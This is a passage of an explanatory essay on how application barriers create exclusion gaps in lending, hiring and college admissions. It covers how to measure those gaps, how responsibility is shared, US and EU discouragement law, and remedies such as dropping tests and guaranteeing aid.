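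Researchers have found the same problem in library and crime records. *Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration* (2026) cites a study of public libraries in which usage figures hid differences in access, because usage depends on both how much people want to use a library and how easily they can. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) looks for areas whose crime records differ from those of similar areas. It treats these areas as places to investigate and does not estimate how many crimes are missing from the records.

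### Who belongs in the benchmark

A benchmark can include people who aren't eligible for the service or don't want it. Suppose a survey finds 500 people in group 2 who would repay a loan, but 100 of them have no use for one. The bank serves 150 of the other 400, so the group's service rate is 37.5 percent, not 30 percent. If the benchmark for group 1 is correct, the exclusion gap falls from 30 points to 22.5.

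Using data from the wrong place can cause similar errors. In *P2NIA*, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2025) simulated an auditor who had no data on the people a model was used on and substituted data on the population of a single state. The audit was considerably biased whichever state the auditor chose.

These are good reasons to report a range, but benchmarks are still useful. For survey error to explain the whole gap in the bank example, the survey would have to count twice as many qualified people in group 2 as there really are, while getting group 1 right. The serious errors are those that affect one group more than the other. If the survey overstates both groups by the same proportion, both service rates are too low, but group 1's is still twice group 2's.

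Interest is harder to measure than eligibility because a barrier can change it. Someone who expects to be refused a loan may say in a survey that she doesn't want one. Excluding everyone who says this would remove some of the people the auditor is trying to count. It would be better to ask whether she would apply if the form took five minutes and she had a good chance of approval. The answers would still be hypothetical, so the auditor could calculate the service rate both with and without the people who say they aren't interested.

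### Sensitive data

Counting absentees by group seems to require data on the race or health of people who have never dealt with the bank. Companies often lack such data even for their own customers. In *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand*, Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues (2021) interviewed 38 people who worked on algorithmic fairness or related policies, and almost all described access to demographic data as a significant obstacle. Most companies that collected their own data knew customers' age and gender, but few outside employment, health care and some financial services had data on race. The reasons included privacy law, since EU rules give race special protection, and concern about public distrust. The paper doesn't conclude that companies should simply collect more data.

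Guessing people's race does not easily solve the problem of missing records. In *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?*, Gosciak, Koenecke and colleagues (2025) studied the records of more than 5 million US patients, many of whose race was recorded late. The delays differed between racial groups, and at individual medical practices they often skewed estimates of a condition's prevalence within a group by 10 percentage points or more. Guessing race from names and addresses was fairly accurate for individuals but did not significantly reduce the errors in measured disparities.

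Measuring an exclusion gap, however, requires only totals for each group. The 311 studies used published census figures for each neighbourhood, so they didn't need data on any caller's race. But neighbourhood figures can't show who within a neighbourhood makes the reports. Faster reporting in whiter areas doesn't prove that white residents report faster than their Black neighbours, and even the flooding study's estimates by race are averages across areas.

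Linked records give more precise answers but carry more risk. A list of eligible people who have never contacted an agency could harm those who stayed away because they feared the authorities. A statistics office can reduce the risk by matching the records itself and giving the agency only the total for each group, leaving out totals small enough to identify someone.

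## Who is responsible for unequal access

A bank that learns how few people in group 2 apply might reply that it can only decide on the applications it receives. A reader can accept every number in the bank example and still agree with the bank, because the size of an exclusion gap doesn't determine who is responsible for closing it.

### The case for answering only to applicants

The bank's reply rests on an argument with four premises:

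1. A decision maker is responsible for someone's exclusion only if it caused the exclusion, gains from it or had undertaken to serve that person.
2. It did not create the barriers that keep people from applying.
3. It gains nothing when they stay away.
4. It never undertook to serve people who don't apply.
5. So it is responsible only for how it treats applicants.

It is reasonable to hold firms responsible only for how they treat the people who apply. A small employer can't know why a stranger didn't apply for its one vacancy. If firms had to answer for everyone they might have served, their responsibilities would have no clear limit, and a firm that spent money on outreach could lose business to rivals that didn't.

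Decision makers often create barriers to access when they choose the form, the opening hours and the documents they ask for. In *Relative notions of fairness*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) point out that a model can satisfy the usual fairness criteria just as well after half of a group's applicants drop out at random. They add that nobody would call a bank fair if it had discouraged those people from applying.

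Many barriers have more than one cause. A job seeker may have a phone but no computer because she is poor, and fail to apply because the employer's form doesn't work on phones. The employer didn't make her poor, but she would apply if it fixed the form.

Decision makers can also gain from low participation. An agency saves money when claimants give up, and a bank has less paperwork when people with modest credit files rarely apply. *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a new credit rule from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, describes a public comment about a worse incentive. Mortgage lenders must report the applicants they refuse but not the people who never applied, so a lender that wants to discriminate has a reason to keep people from applying.

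Often, though, the bank loses from unequal access too. In the first bank example, it missed out on 300 people in group 2 who would have repaid but never applied. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, a press release from a consumer group involved in the lawsuit, cites an estimate that financial institutions would earn $2 billion more a year if they offered Black customers the same access to their products as white customers. Gaining from unequal access also doesn't create a duty by itself, just as a shop that sells umbrellas gains from rain without being to blame for it. The gain matters mainly when it gives a decision maker a reason to keep a barrier it could remove.

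Decision makers differ in whether they have committed to serving everyone. A public agency usually has, because the law that creates a benefit also defines who is entitled to it. US banks have a duty under the Community Reinvestment Act to help meet the credit needs of the areas where they take deposits, but the Act doesn't cover lenders that take no deposits. An employer with one vacancy has promised nothing to the people who could do the job well.

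### Three views of equal opportunity

The first premise is harder to assess. It implies that a decision maker owes nothing to people whose disadvantage it neither caused nor profits from, unless it has promised to serve them. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan distinguish three views of equal opportunity that bear on this claim.

| View | What fairness requires | Who should act | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
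| Narrow | Treating people alike if they are now equally qualified | The decision maker | Nobody, because more relevant criteria also help the decision maker |
| Middle | Discounting differences in qualifications that come from past injustice or misfortune | The decision maker, especially at turning points such as college admission | The decision maker, which may pass on the cost |
| Broad | Giving people of equal ability and ambition equal chances over their whole lives | The government | Taxpayers |

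Only the middle view directly contradicts the premise. Someone who holds the broad view can think the exclusion of group 2 is deeply unjust and still deny that the bank is responsible for fixing it.

Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan note that the middle view, taken to its conclusion, could require a bank to make a large loan to someone who can't repay it, because she could have repaid it in a world without past oppression. They find the view more plausible in hiring, where an employer can sometimes teach the missing skills. But the employee may leave for another firm before the employer recovers the cost of the training.

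All three views concern people whose qualifications someone assesses. Extending them to people who never apply requires deciding whether the application process is part of the decision. Narayanan (2026) argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that fairness is a property of the whole decision-making system, including the organization, the people it decides on and the society around them. On that account, a bank can't judge its model's fairness separately from the application form that supplies the model's data.

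### Bottlenecks

The legal scholar Joseph Fishkin is concerned with how many routes to a good life pass through the same narrow place, which he calls a bottleneck. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2024) applies his theory to algorithms.

They use a thought experiment from the philosopher Bernard Williams. In an imaginary society, warriors receive all the wealth and esteem, and a contest at age 16 decides who becomes one. The contest measures only what matters in battle, but the children of warriors have a large advantage because they are better fed and trained. Suppose the society then sends every child to the same warrior academy from birth. The contest becomes much fairer, but a child whose talent is for crafts or scholarship still has no way to succeed.

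A bottleneck is more severe when it affects more people and opportunities, and when it is a strict requirement rather than a preference. It is more legitimate when it is better justified. Jain and colleagues argue that a severe bottleneck needs attention even when it is legitimate, so someone may have a reason to act when nobody has done anything wrong.

Someone other than the decision maker may also be best placed to act. An employer can't see whom its competitors reject, so Jain and colleagues want regulators to look for people whom many employers turn away. Such an audit would still miss people who never applied to any of them.

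An intermediary sometimes shapes the applicant pool. Jain and colleagues describe how LinkedIn's job recommendation algorithms referred more men than women to open roles. The algorithms were designed to maximize applications, and men were more likely to apply even when they didn't meet the qualifications. An employer that treated all its applicants alike would still have had an imbalanced pool, though it didn't cause the imbalance.

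### An employer, a lender and a college

Suppose an employer hiring delivery drivers uses an application form that doesn't work on a phone, and many qualified people in group 2 have no computer. Owning a computer has little to do with driving a van, yet two equally good drivers have different chances of getting the job if only one has a computer. Even someone who holds the narrow view should object if they count the form as part of the hiring process. Fixing the form would probably cost little and bring the employer more good candidates.

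The employer is still partly responsible if it bought the form from a software vendor, because it chose the form and can ask for a repair. But the vendor's share of the responsibility grows with the number of customers. If one employer uses the form, a driver without a computer loses one chance among many. If 60 of the 100 local employers use it, she loses 60 chances, and the vendor could restore them all with one repair. Such concentration is realistic, since more than 30 percent of the 100 largest US companies use the same résumé-screening service, according to Jain and colleagues.

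The lender's case is harder. Suppose it has no branch in the district where most of group 2 lives. If it stayed away because of the residents' race, it is at fault on all three views. But suppose it stayed away because a branch would cost $400,000 a year and bring in $300,000. On the narrow view, the lender owes residents only fair treatment if they apply. On the middle view, its responsibility depends on why the branch would lose money. If the district is poor because banks refused to lend there for decades, the lender should bear some of the $100,000 loss, perhaps by charging its other customers slightly more. On the broad view, the government should cover the loss.

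Narayanan discusses a similar case, in which Amazon chose neighbourhoods for free same-day delivery in 2016 based on cost and efficiency. An investigation found that Black residents were less than half as likely as white residents to live in the chosen areas. Narayanan considers Amazon's approach unjust because it perpetuates old inequalities, but he doubts that any definition of fairness can settle how much of the country's past injustice one company should make up for. He thinks that is a matter for democratic politics. The Community Reinvestment Act is a partial political answer for banks.

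The lender's responsibility also depends on conditions in the district. Its lack of a branch matters less if three other banks have branches there. Distance may also not be the main barrier. After US Social Security offices closed, the longer journey accounted for only 4 percent of the fall in applications. If residents don't apply because the lender requires documents they don't have, a branch might help little, and the lender would be responsible for that requirement.

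The college's applicants come from well-funded and badly funded schools, and some have weaker records as a result. The college didn't create this barrier and can't remove it by redesigning a form. On the narrow view, it may rank applicants by grades and test scores. On the middle view, it should judge what they achieved against the opportunities they had. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan give the example of a Texas law that guarantees admission to state-funded universities for students in the top 10 percent of their high school class. The college may also have to pay for summer courses, and the students it helps may get lower grades for years before they do equally well in the labour market. On the broad view, the government should give poorer children schools as good as those of richer children.

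An applicant with better grades who loses his place might object that he did nothing to cause the inequality. The economist John Roemer traces such disputes to disagreement about "when the competition starts". The applicant has earned his place if it starts with the application, but if it can't start until children have had comparable schooling, his better grades partly reflect a head start.

None of this helps people who never apply to college. If most good jobs require a degree, the degree is a severe bottleneck, and an employer that drops an unnecessary degree requirement could do more for them than any admissions policy.

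### Discouraged applicants in US employment law

Since the 1970s, American courts have dealt with cases involving people who never applied for a job, and their decisions have depended largely on whether the employer set the barrier. In Griggs v. Duke Power (1971), the Supreme Court allowed workers to bring disparate-impact claims under Title VII, the federal law on employment discrimination. Workers can use these claims to challenge a neutral-looking requirement that excludes one group more than another and has no good business reason.

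Teamsters v. United States (1977) concerned intentional discrimination. A trucking company had reserved its long-distance driving jobs almost entirely for white men. In 1971 it had 1,828 long-distance drivers, of whom 8 were Black and 5 had Spanish surnames. Many Black and Hispanic employees in other jobs had never asked for a transfer. The Court held that they could still receive a remedy. It reasoned that if an employer hung a "Whites Only" sign on the door of its hiring office, the victims would include people who read the sign and left without applying.

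Each employee had to prove that he was qualified and would have applied if the company hadn't discriminated. The second requirement resembles the test for an access barrier, which is whether the person would apply if the barrier were removed. It is hard to prove years later that one would have applied.

In Dothard v. Rawlinson (1977), Dianne Rawlinson challenged Alabama's height and weight minimums for prison guards. Together, the minimums excluded about 41 percent of American women and less than 1 percent of men. Alabama objected that she should have used figures for actual applicants. The Court accepted the national figures because women who knew they were too short or too light might not have applied, which would make the applicant figures misleading. Rawlinson won on this point, but the Court let Alabama exclude women from some guard jobs in its men's maximum-security prisons.

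The Court limited employers' responsibility in Wards Cove v. Atonio (1989). It held that an employer's selection methods have no disparate impact if few minority workers hold skilled jobs because few qualified ones apply, and the employer isn't to blame for that shortage. In effect, the Court adopted a version of the bank's argument. An employer may be responsible when its own rules keep people from applying, but usually not when bad schools or poor transport do. Congress later changed other parts of the decision.

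Federal agencies now do much less to enforce disparate-impact law. In April 2025 an executive order made it US policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing such claims in August 2026. The EEOC has also moved to rescind its hiring guidelines. But an executive order can't repeal Title VII or overrule Griggs, so workers can still bring disparate-impact claims themselves.

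### The US rule on discouraging borrowers

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate against an "applicant", which it defines as a person who applies for credit. Read literally, it doesn't protect people whom a lender discourages from applying. In 1975 the Federal Reserve Board, which then wrote the rules under the Act, therefore banned lenders from discouraging applications. The CFPB, which now writes the rules, explains that without this ban a lender could post a sign offering credit only to people under 65, and arguably wouldn't break the law with respect to people who didn't apply because of the sign.

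The CFPB's case against Townstone Financial tested whether the Board had the power to ban lenders from discouraging people from applying. Townstone, a Chicago mortgage lender, ran a radio show whose hosts talked about "hoodlum weekend" on the city's largely Black South Side. The CFPB sued in 2020, alleging that such remarks discouraged Black people from applying. A trial judge dismissed the case, ruling that the Act protects only applicants. In 2024 a federal appeals court reversed the dismissal, holding that the ban is consistent with the Act. Townstone settled that year for $105,000. In 2025 the CFPB, under new leadership, asked the court to cancel the settlement, but the judge refused.

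The CFPB then narrowed the ban itself. It published the new rule on April 22, 2026. The rule took effect on July 21, according to *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a summary by the law firm Cooley.

| What the lender does | Before July 21, 2026 | Since July 21, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tells a retired man not to bother applying | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Avoids opening branches in Black neighbourhoods | Regulators could treat it as discouragement | Not discouragement |
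| Encourages only one group to apply | Regulators could treat it as discouraging others | Not discouragement |
| Uses a neutral test that excludes one group more, without a business need | Could be unlawful because of its effect | Lawful, unless the lender intended it as a proxy for a protected trait |

A lender now breaks the ban only if it uses words or images that it knows, or has reason to know, would lead a reasonable person to expect a refusal or worse terms because of a protected trait. The rule lists some permitted statements, including support for the police and advice to check a neighbourhood's crime figures. Several commenters noticed that these examples closely resemble Townstone's remarks.

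The CFPB argues that the Act's text doesn't mention effects, and that the old ban had discouraged lawful speech and ordinary business decisions. It also worries that fear of disparate-impact claims leads lenders to take race into account. Critics replied that lenders can keep people away without saying anything discouraging. They also warned that a lender could hang a sign reading "Whites encouraged to apply", since the rule states that encouragement aimed at one group can't discourage another.

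One industry commenter asked the CFPB to confirm that a lender doesn't discriminate merely by receiving fewer applications than its competitors. The CFPB declined and left that question to the courts. A low participation rate may therefore still be evidence of intentional discrimination, though it's unclear how much weight a judge would give it.

The Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans, still allows disparate-impact claims under a 2015 Supreme Court ruling. A mortgage lender that avoids a Black neighbourhood could therefore still face a lawsuit, while a lender that offers only small personal loans faces less legal risk. The new rule also bars for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible for special credit programs, which some lenders had used to reach excluded groups.

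The public will also have less data on small business lending. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* describes a separate rule of May 1, 2026, under which lenders no longer have to report why they refused a small business or what they charged it.

On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to overturn the April rule's main changes. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* reports that this was the second lawsuit against the rule. Rouzer says the old ban had stopped lenders from avoiding Black communities when they chose branch sites.

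### Mandated audits in New York and the European Union

New York City's Local Law 144 requires annual bias audits that cover only people who apply, so an employer whose application form fails on phones could pass easily. When a hiring tool scores people instead of accepting or rejecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. If there are too few real records, the auditor may use test data, so the published ratio of these shares might not describe any of the employer's own applicants.

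Compliance appears to be weak. Galdón-Clavell cites a 2024 study by Wright and colleagues, which found that only 5 percent of 391 employers had posted an audit. Some of the others may have had nothing to post, because the law covers only tools that play a large part in the decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. By Galdón-Clavell's account, nearly all the posted audits reported ratios above four-fifths. This is weak evidence of fair hiring, because employers with bad results have a reason not to publish them. A 2025 study by Gerchick and colleagues examined the 116 publicly available audits and judged them incomplete as evaluations of bias.

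European law already treats some discouragement of applicants as discrimination. In the Feryn case (2008), a Belgian employer said publicly that it would not hire people of a certain ethnic origin. The EU's Court of Justice held that this was discrimination even though no rejected applicant had come forward, because such a statement would deter people from applying.

The EU's AI Act goes further in some respects. Its high-risk category includes systems that target job advertisements as well as those that filter applications, so its duties can begin before anyone applies. The category also includes many systems used for credit scoring, public benefits and college admissions. Developers must use data that are sufficiently representative and suit the people on whom the system is meant to be used. For a lender, these people could be its applicants or everyone in its market, and the Act is unclear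 on which. On the broader reading, if Barcelona Activa's records were used for a system meant to serve the whole city, their lack of people aged 55 and over would be a serious defect.

Developers must also monitor their systems after release. Galdón-Clavell points out that the organizations using a system hold much of the information needed for this, such as who applied and who reached a shortlist. In Barcelona, the agency had the records but couldn't see how TalentClue ranked candidates. The platform also let staff filter candidates by age and sex, and nobody recorded when they did so, so the agency can't establish whether its staff filtered out older people.

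Before public bodies and credit scorers first use a high-risk system, the Act requires them to describe the groups it is likely to affect. An agency could mention people who can't get through its online form, but it doesn't have to count them.

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. According to Galdón-Clavell, a simplification package agreed in May 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027, giving employers and lenders in the EU about 16 more months to comply.

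## What reduces exclusion

In the first bank example, 300 of group 2's 500 qualified people never applied, so a better model couldn't help them. To serve them, the bank has to get them to apply.

*Closing the Gap* (Dynarski, Libassi and colleagues, 2021) cites a study of American students who attended less selective colleges than their records would have allowed. Of these students, 72 percent had not applied to any college that closely matched their records, and only 6 percent had applied to one and been rejected. A change in how colleges judge applications could have helped the 6 percent, but not the 72 percent.

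Most remedies do more about one of a barrier's two effects than about the other.

| Remedy | People who stay away | Applicants with weakened records |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the threshold for one group | Little effect, unless they hear about it | More of them succeed, including some who are unqualified |
| Drop a required test | People who couldn't take it can now apply | A low score no longer counts against them, but a high one can't help |
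| Make the test free for everyone | People who couldn't afford it can now apply | Their records gain a score |
| Subsidize applications | Helps if cost was the obstacle | Little effect |
| Guarantee the price before people apply | Helps if uncertainty was the obstacle | Little effect |
| Help people with the form | Helps those who accept the help | Their records become more complete |
| Enrol people automatically | Helps those who appear in other records | Helps if the other records are accurate |

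### A test that informs and excludes

Dropping a test is the hardest of these to judge because it removes both a barrier and useful information. *Dropping Standardized Testing for Admissions Trades Off Information and Access* (Garg, Li and Monachou, 2026) models a college deciding whether to require a test such as the SAT.

The model has two groups of students with the same range of skill. The college can't observe skill, so it estimates it from evidence such as grades, recommendation letters and test scores. Each piece of evidence equals the student's skill plus an error, and the errors may vary more for group 2, perhaps because the college doesn't know that group's high schools. Some students have no access to the test, and they can't apply if the college requires it. The college has places for fewer than half of all students and admits the applicants with the highest estimated skill.

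The college knows how each kind of evidence behaves in each group. If teachers write weaker letters for group 2, it can allow for that. But it can't remove the random part of the error. When the evidence is noisy, the college's best estimate for every student stays close to the average, so few members of group 2 look outstanding. If skill has a variance of 1, the variance of a group's estimates is

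P ÷ (1 + P)

where P is the total precision of the evidence, found by adding up 1 ÷ (error variance) for each piece.

In one of Garg and colleagues' illustrations, the groups are equally large and the college admits a fifth of all students. It sees a test score and one other piece of evidence. Both have an error variance of 1, except that the variance of the other evidence is 5 for group 2. With the test, P is therefore 2 for group 1 and 1.2 for group 2, and without it P falls to 1 and 0.2.

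The table applies the formula to this case. Average skill is in standard deviations above the mean. The last two columns give the chance of admission for a highly skilled student, 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. Students who can't apply count as not admitted.

| College's policy | Group 2's share of places | Average skill of those admitted | Highly skilled student, group 1 | Highly skilled student, group 2 |
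|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requires the test, and everyone can take it | 47% | 1.09 | 77% | 63% |
| Requires the test, and two thirds of group 2 can take it | 38% | 1.02 | 83% | 47% |
| Requires the test, and 40% of group 2 can take it | 27% | 0.95 | 88% | 31% |
| Drops the test | 34% | 0.80 | 73% | 30% |

Dropping the test raises group 2's share of places if fewer than about 56 percent of the group can take it. Garg and colleagues prove that such a threshold exists. Its level depends on how informative the evidence is for each group.

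The last two columns show an exclusion gap for highly skilled students. When 40 percent of group 2 can take the test, dropping it narrows this gap from 57 percentage points to 43. But highly skilled students in group 2 don't benefit, since their chance of admission is about 30 percent with or without the test. The gap narrows because the chance falls for highly skilled students in group 1. Group 2 gets more places, but they go to less skilled students whom the college can't tell apart from the highly skilled ones.

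If everyone can take the test, dropping it always lowers the average skill of the students admitted from each group. It can still raise group 2's share, but only if the test was much more informative about group 1 than about group 2.

### The Texas simulations

Garg and colleagues also fitted their model to the records of students who enrolled at the University of Texas at Austin between 1992 and 1997. They measured skill by grades after the first year of college, and put students from the less privileged half of high schools in group 2. In each simulation, 10,000 students competed for 1,000 places. Everyone in group 1 took the test, but only 40 percent of group 2 did. The gap is similar in California, where lower-income students are 38 percent as likely as higher-income students to take the SAT.

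The researchers varied the other evidence and which members of group 2 took the test. In some simulations, a random 40 percent took it. In others, students decided whether the test was worth its cost, so those with stronger records took it.

| Other evidence | Who in group 2 takes the test | Average grade, with and without the test | Group 2's share, with and without the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school class rank | A random 40% | 3.38 and 3.33 | 24% and 36% |
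| High school class rank | The 40% who expect to benefit | 3.42 and 3.33 | 41% and 36% |
| First-year college grades | A random 40% | 3.66 and 3.74 | 29% and 52% |
| First-year college grades | The 40% who expect to benefit | 3.76 and 3.74 | 52.5% and 52.4% |

Dropping the test improved both measures in the third row, made both worse in the second and fourth, and gave a mixed result in the first. So the number of people a barrier keeps away is not enough to decide whether to remove it. If the strongest 40 percent of group 2 take the test anyway, the college loses little by requiring it.

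The third row relies on first-year college grades, which a college doesn't have for students straight from high school. The simulations also depend on an invented barrier, because almost all of the real applicants had test scores. Garg and colleagues present the simulations as examples of what can happen, not as advice for any particular college.

A college's best policy can also depend on what other colleges do. In a simulation with two colleges and an expensive test, the more popular college did best by requiring the test if the other college did and dropping it if the other had, because few students would pay for a test that only one college required.

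### Colleges that dropped or restored tests

Before the pandemic, colleges that stopped requiring admission test scores usually enrolled a more diverse student body. The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education's *How Optional Test-Score Admissions Requirements Affect Student Diversity* (2025) describes a study of more than 1,500 American colleges from 2003 to 2019, over 200 of which eliminated the requirement. The gains shrank or disappeared at colleges that had recently lost money or students, or that still prioritized measures such as test scores and class rank, according to UC Davis' *Universities That Eliminated Admission Test Requirements Saw Gains in Student Body Diversity*.

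Many more colleges made tests optional during the pandemic, and the results have been mixed. Most of these policies let applicants choose whether to send a score, whereas the college in Garg and colleagues' model ignores scores.

*New Evidence on the Effect of Changes in College Admissions Policies* (Bloem, Edwards and colleagues, 2025) examined about 60 selective colleges. The researchers work for the College Board, which owns the SAT. Applications rose by 38 percent between 2020 and 2024, but the socioeconomic mix of students didn't change. At the most selective private colleges, the share of new students from underrepresented minorities rose by 3.8 percentage points when tests became optional, then fell by 2.8 points in 2024, after the Supreme Court restricted the use of race in admissions. FutureEd's *From the Field* reports that after one private university in the Midwest made tests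 optional, its pools of applicants and admitted students became larger and more diverse, but the policy didn't affect who enrolled.

In *Test-Optional College Admissions* (2025), Avery, Shi and Magouirk used data from the largest US application platform and found that underrepresented students did not apply to elite colleges at higher rates after tests became optional. But these colleges did enroll more students with high grades and lower test scores, especially students from lower-income families and those whose parents didn't go to college. This suggests that the policy mainly helped students whose scores had been the weak part of their record, and did little to attract those who had not been applying.

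Optional tests can also create a new barrier, because applicants have to guess whether their scores will help them. Sacerdote, Staiger and Tine (2025) studied their own college, Dartmouth, in *How Test Optional Policies in College Admissions Disproportionately Harm High Achieving Applicants*. Applications rose by 35 percent after tests became optional, but the share from less advantaged applicants fell from about 25 to 20 percent, so their number rose only slightly. Of all applicants, 46 percent withheld their scores.

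The researchers could see scores that Dartmouth's admissions office had ignored, because some students had sent a score and later asked the office not to use it. Among less advantaged applicants with an SAT score of at least 1420 out of 1600, Dartmouth admitted an estimated 10.2 percent of those who reported their score and 2.9 percent of those who withheld it. Applicants who withheld scores may have been weaker in other ways, so reporting may not account for the whole difference. But reporting a high score helped most for applicants from high schools that sent Dartmouth few applicants, as one would expect from Garg and colleagues' model.

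The EduLedger reports that first-generation students were less likely to send test scores at nearly every level of high school grades. It also lists MIT, Harvard, Yale and Dartmouth among the colleges that have restored their test requirements. MIT said in 2022 that scores helped it identify disadvantaged students whose schools offered no advanced courses.

Making the test free for everyone removes much of the barrier and lets a college keep the information that scores provide. On every measure in the earlier table, this policy does better than dropping the test. Garg and colleagues cite research by Joshua Hyman, who found that for every ten poor students who score well enough for college, another five would score that well but never take a test. Several states now pay for all public school students to take the SAT or ACT, often during the school day.

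### A guarantee before applying

Michigan is one of these states, and researchers could use its test records to find strong students who might never have applied to a selective college. Dynarski and colleagues worked with the University of Michigan on an experiment called HAIL. They used state data to identify 3,910 students with high grades and scores whose low family incomes qualified them for free or subsidized school meals. The students attended about 500 high schools a year, which the researchers randomly divided into two groups.

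In the autumns of 2015 and 2016, students at half the schools received a brightly coloured packet in the mail with an offer of four years of free tuition and fees, worth $60,000, if the university admitted them. They didn't have to fill in any financial aid forms to get it. The other students received the university's usual brochures. The university already gave nearly all students this poor enough aid to cover tuition, so the offer mainly let them know earlier that they wouldn't have to pay it.

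| Share of all targeted students | Usual brochures | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 26% | 68% |
| Admitted | 15% | 32% |
| Enrolled | 12% | 27% |

The second row is close to a service rate because it includes students who never applied. The rate more than doubled, although the offer gave no advantage in admissions.

In a second experiment, Burland and Dynarski separated the effect of the guarantee from that of the encouragement by comparing the unconditional offer with one that required proof of need. Both came with a personal letter from the university's president. Inside Higher Ed reports that the unconditional offer raised applications by 28 percentage points and enrolment by 9, while the conditional offer raised applications by 8 points and had no significant effect on enrolment. The guarantee therefore seems to have mattered more than the letter. The unconditional offer had a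 smaller effect on enrolment than in the first experiment. Dynarski's explanation, according to The Hechinger Report, is that more low-income families had learned about financial aid by then, so more students applied without the guarantee.

*Degrees of Mobility* (Burland, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) followed the students from the first experiment for six years. By then, 63 percent of each group had earned a bachelor's degree. But the guarantee raised the share with a degree from a highly selective college from 14 to 26 percent, and more students finished within four years. The guarantee changed which colleges students attended, but updated records led the researchers to withdraw an earlier finding that it had raised overall college attendance.

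A remedy can narrow a gap by income or region without narrowing one by race. The HAIL offer narrowed the gap in enrolment between urban and rural schools from 14 points to 7.6. But 85 percent of the students who applied because of the offer were white, compared with 61 percent of those who would have applied anyway.

### Subsidies, automatic enrolment and help with forms

A subsidy can bring in a group that finds applying too expensive, but it works well only if enough of those who respond are qualified. *Classification Under Strategic Self-Selection* adds subsidies to its model of job applicants who face a costly trial period. A subsidy lowers that cost, so a group may apply even if a smaller share of those who pass the screen are qualified.

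In the earlier example, where a job was worth 1 and the trial cost 0.5, the second group stayed away because only 40 percent of those who passed the screen were qualified. A subsidy of 0.1 per person would be enough for this group to apply. For every 100 people on trial, it would cost 10 and lead to 40 hires, or 0.25 per hire. If only 5 percent of the whole group were qualified, instead of 20 percent, the same kind of screen would pass a group in which 10 percent were qualified, and the subsidy would have to be 0.4. For every 100 people on trial, it would then cost 40 and lead to 10 hires, or 4 per hire, which is four times what the job is worth to the person who gets it.

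An employer that wants to avoid the group could also retrain its model to cancel the effect of a small subsidy. A subsidy guarantees that the group applies only if it brings the cost of the trial below the share of qualified people in the whole group. In the first case, that would take a subsidy of more than 0.3, and the employer's scores would also have to rank people in roughly the right order.

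Automatic enrolment removes the application. In Michigan, children whose families already receive food stamps or cash welfare qualify for subsidized school meals without a form, through a match between two state databases. This deals with both effects of a barrier, because families don't have to apply and can't hurt their case by filling in a form badly. But it misses eligible families who receive no other benefit, and an error in one database can spread to another program. It also suits benefits better than loans, since a bank can't lend to people who haven't asked.

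When people do have to apply, personal help seems to work better than information. In the Pennsylvania experiment with food benefits, more people enrolled when they were offered help by phone along with a letter than when they got only the letter. Dynarski and colleagues cite an experiment in which professionals helped families fill out college financial aid forms. The help raised the share of students who completed two years of college by 8 percentage points, from a base of 40 percent. Giving families detailed information about aid without the help had no effect.

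An AI assistant could provide similar help cheaply and at any hour, but its effect on the exclusion gap would depend on who used it. Suppose an assistant raised participation in the first bank example from 80 to 90 percent in group 1 and from 40 to 44 percent in group 2. The bank would serve more people in both groups, but the gap would grow from 30 to 34.5 points. A trial should offer the assistant to people at random and compare service rates by group, because the number of completed forms would not show whether the gap had narrowed.

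### Lower thresholds for one group

A lower threshold for one group can make decisions more accurate if a barrier has screened that group more strictly on something the file doesn't show. In the earlier example of informal income, applicants with modest files repaid at a rate of 70 percent in group 1 and 90 percent in group 2. A bank that wants at least 80 percent of its borrowers to repay would be right to accept modest files from group 2 and refuse them from group 1, but only while group 2's burdensome form stays in place.

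When Dartmouth required tests, it in effect had a lower threshold for less advantaged applicants. Among applicants who scored between 1400 and 1440, it admitted 8.0 percent of the less advantaged and 3.8 percent of the others. Sacerdote and colleagues think the admissions office was impressed by high scores from students who had faced obstacles, and that it may also have wanted to increase social mobility. Someone who holds the middle view of equal opportunity could defend the policy on those grounds. The lower threshold doesn't seem to have been a correction for inaccurate scores, since Friedman, Sacerdote and colleagues found that test scores at a larger set of elite colleges did not underpredict how well less advantaged students would do.

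A lower threshold can lead a college to admit more people from a group, but it doesn't help the college recognize which of them are most skilled. Garg and colleagues make this point about affirmative action. US law also often forbids separate thresholds by race or sex.

### When wider access does harm

Wider access can hurt people if it draws them away from something better. Burland and colleagues describe a small tuition discount in Massachusetts that drew strong students into public colleges. These colleges were, on average, of lower quality than the private colleges the students would otherwise have attended, and the students' chance of graduating fell by 2.5 percentage points. HAIL instead moved students to a better university, with a 91 percent graduation rate.

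The service rate can hide this kind of harm. In the bank examples, a woman who repays a very expensive loan by skipping meals counts as qualified and served, although she might have been better off without the loan. This is a good reason to redefine Y so that Y = 1 only for people who would both repay and benefit. The risk of harm only weakly supports keeping the barrier, because a difficult form doesn't single out the people the loan would harm.

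Applying can also expose people to surveillance. Suppose a benefits agency shares its applicants' addresses with the immigration authorities. A mother without legal status might then not apply for a benefit her child is entitled to. A shorter form wouldn't remove her reason for staying away, and it might attract other parents who don't know about the data sharing. The sharing is itself an access barrier, which the agency could lower by keeping the addresses to itself. Remedies that spare people paperwork, such as HAIL and automatic school meals, raise a similar problem because they depend on officials using families' records for a purpose the families may not have expected.

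### When the figures get worse at first

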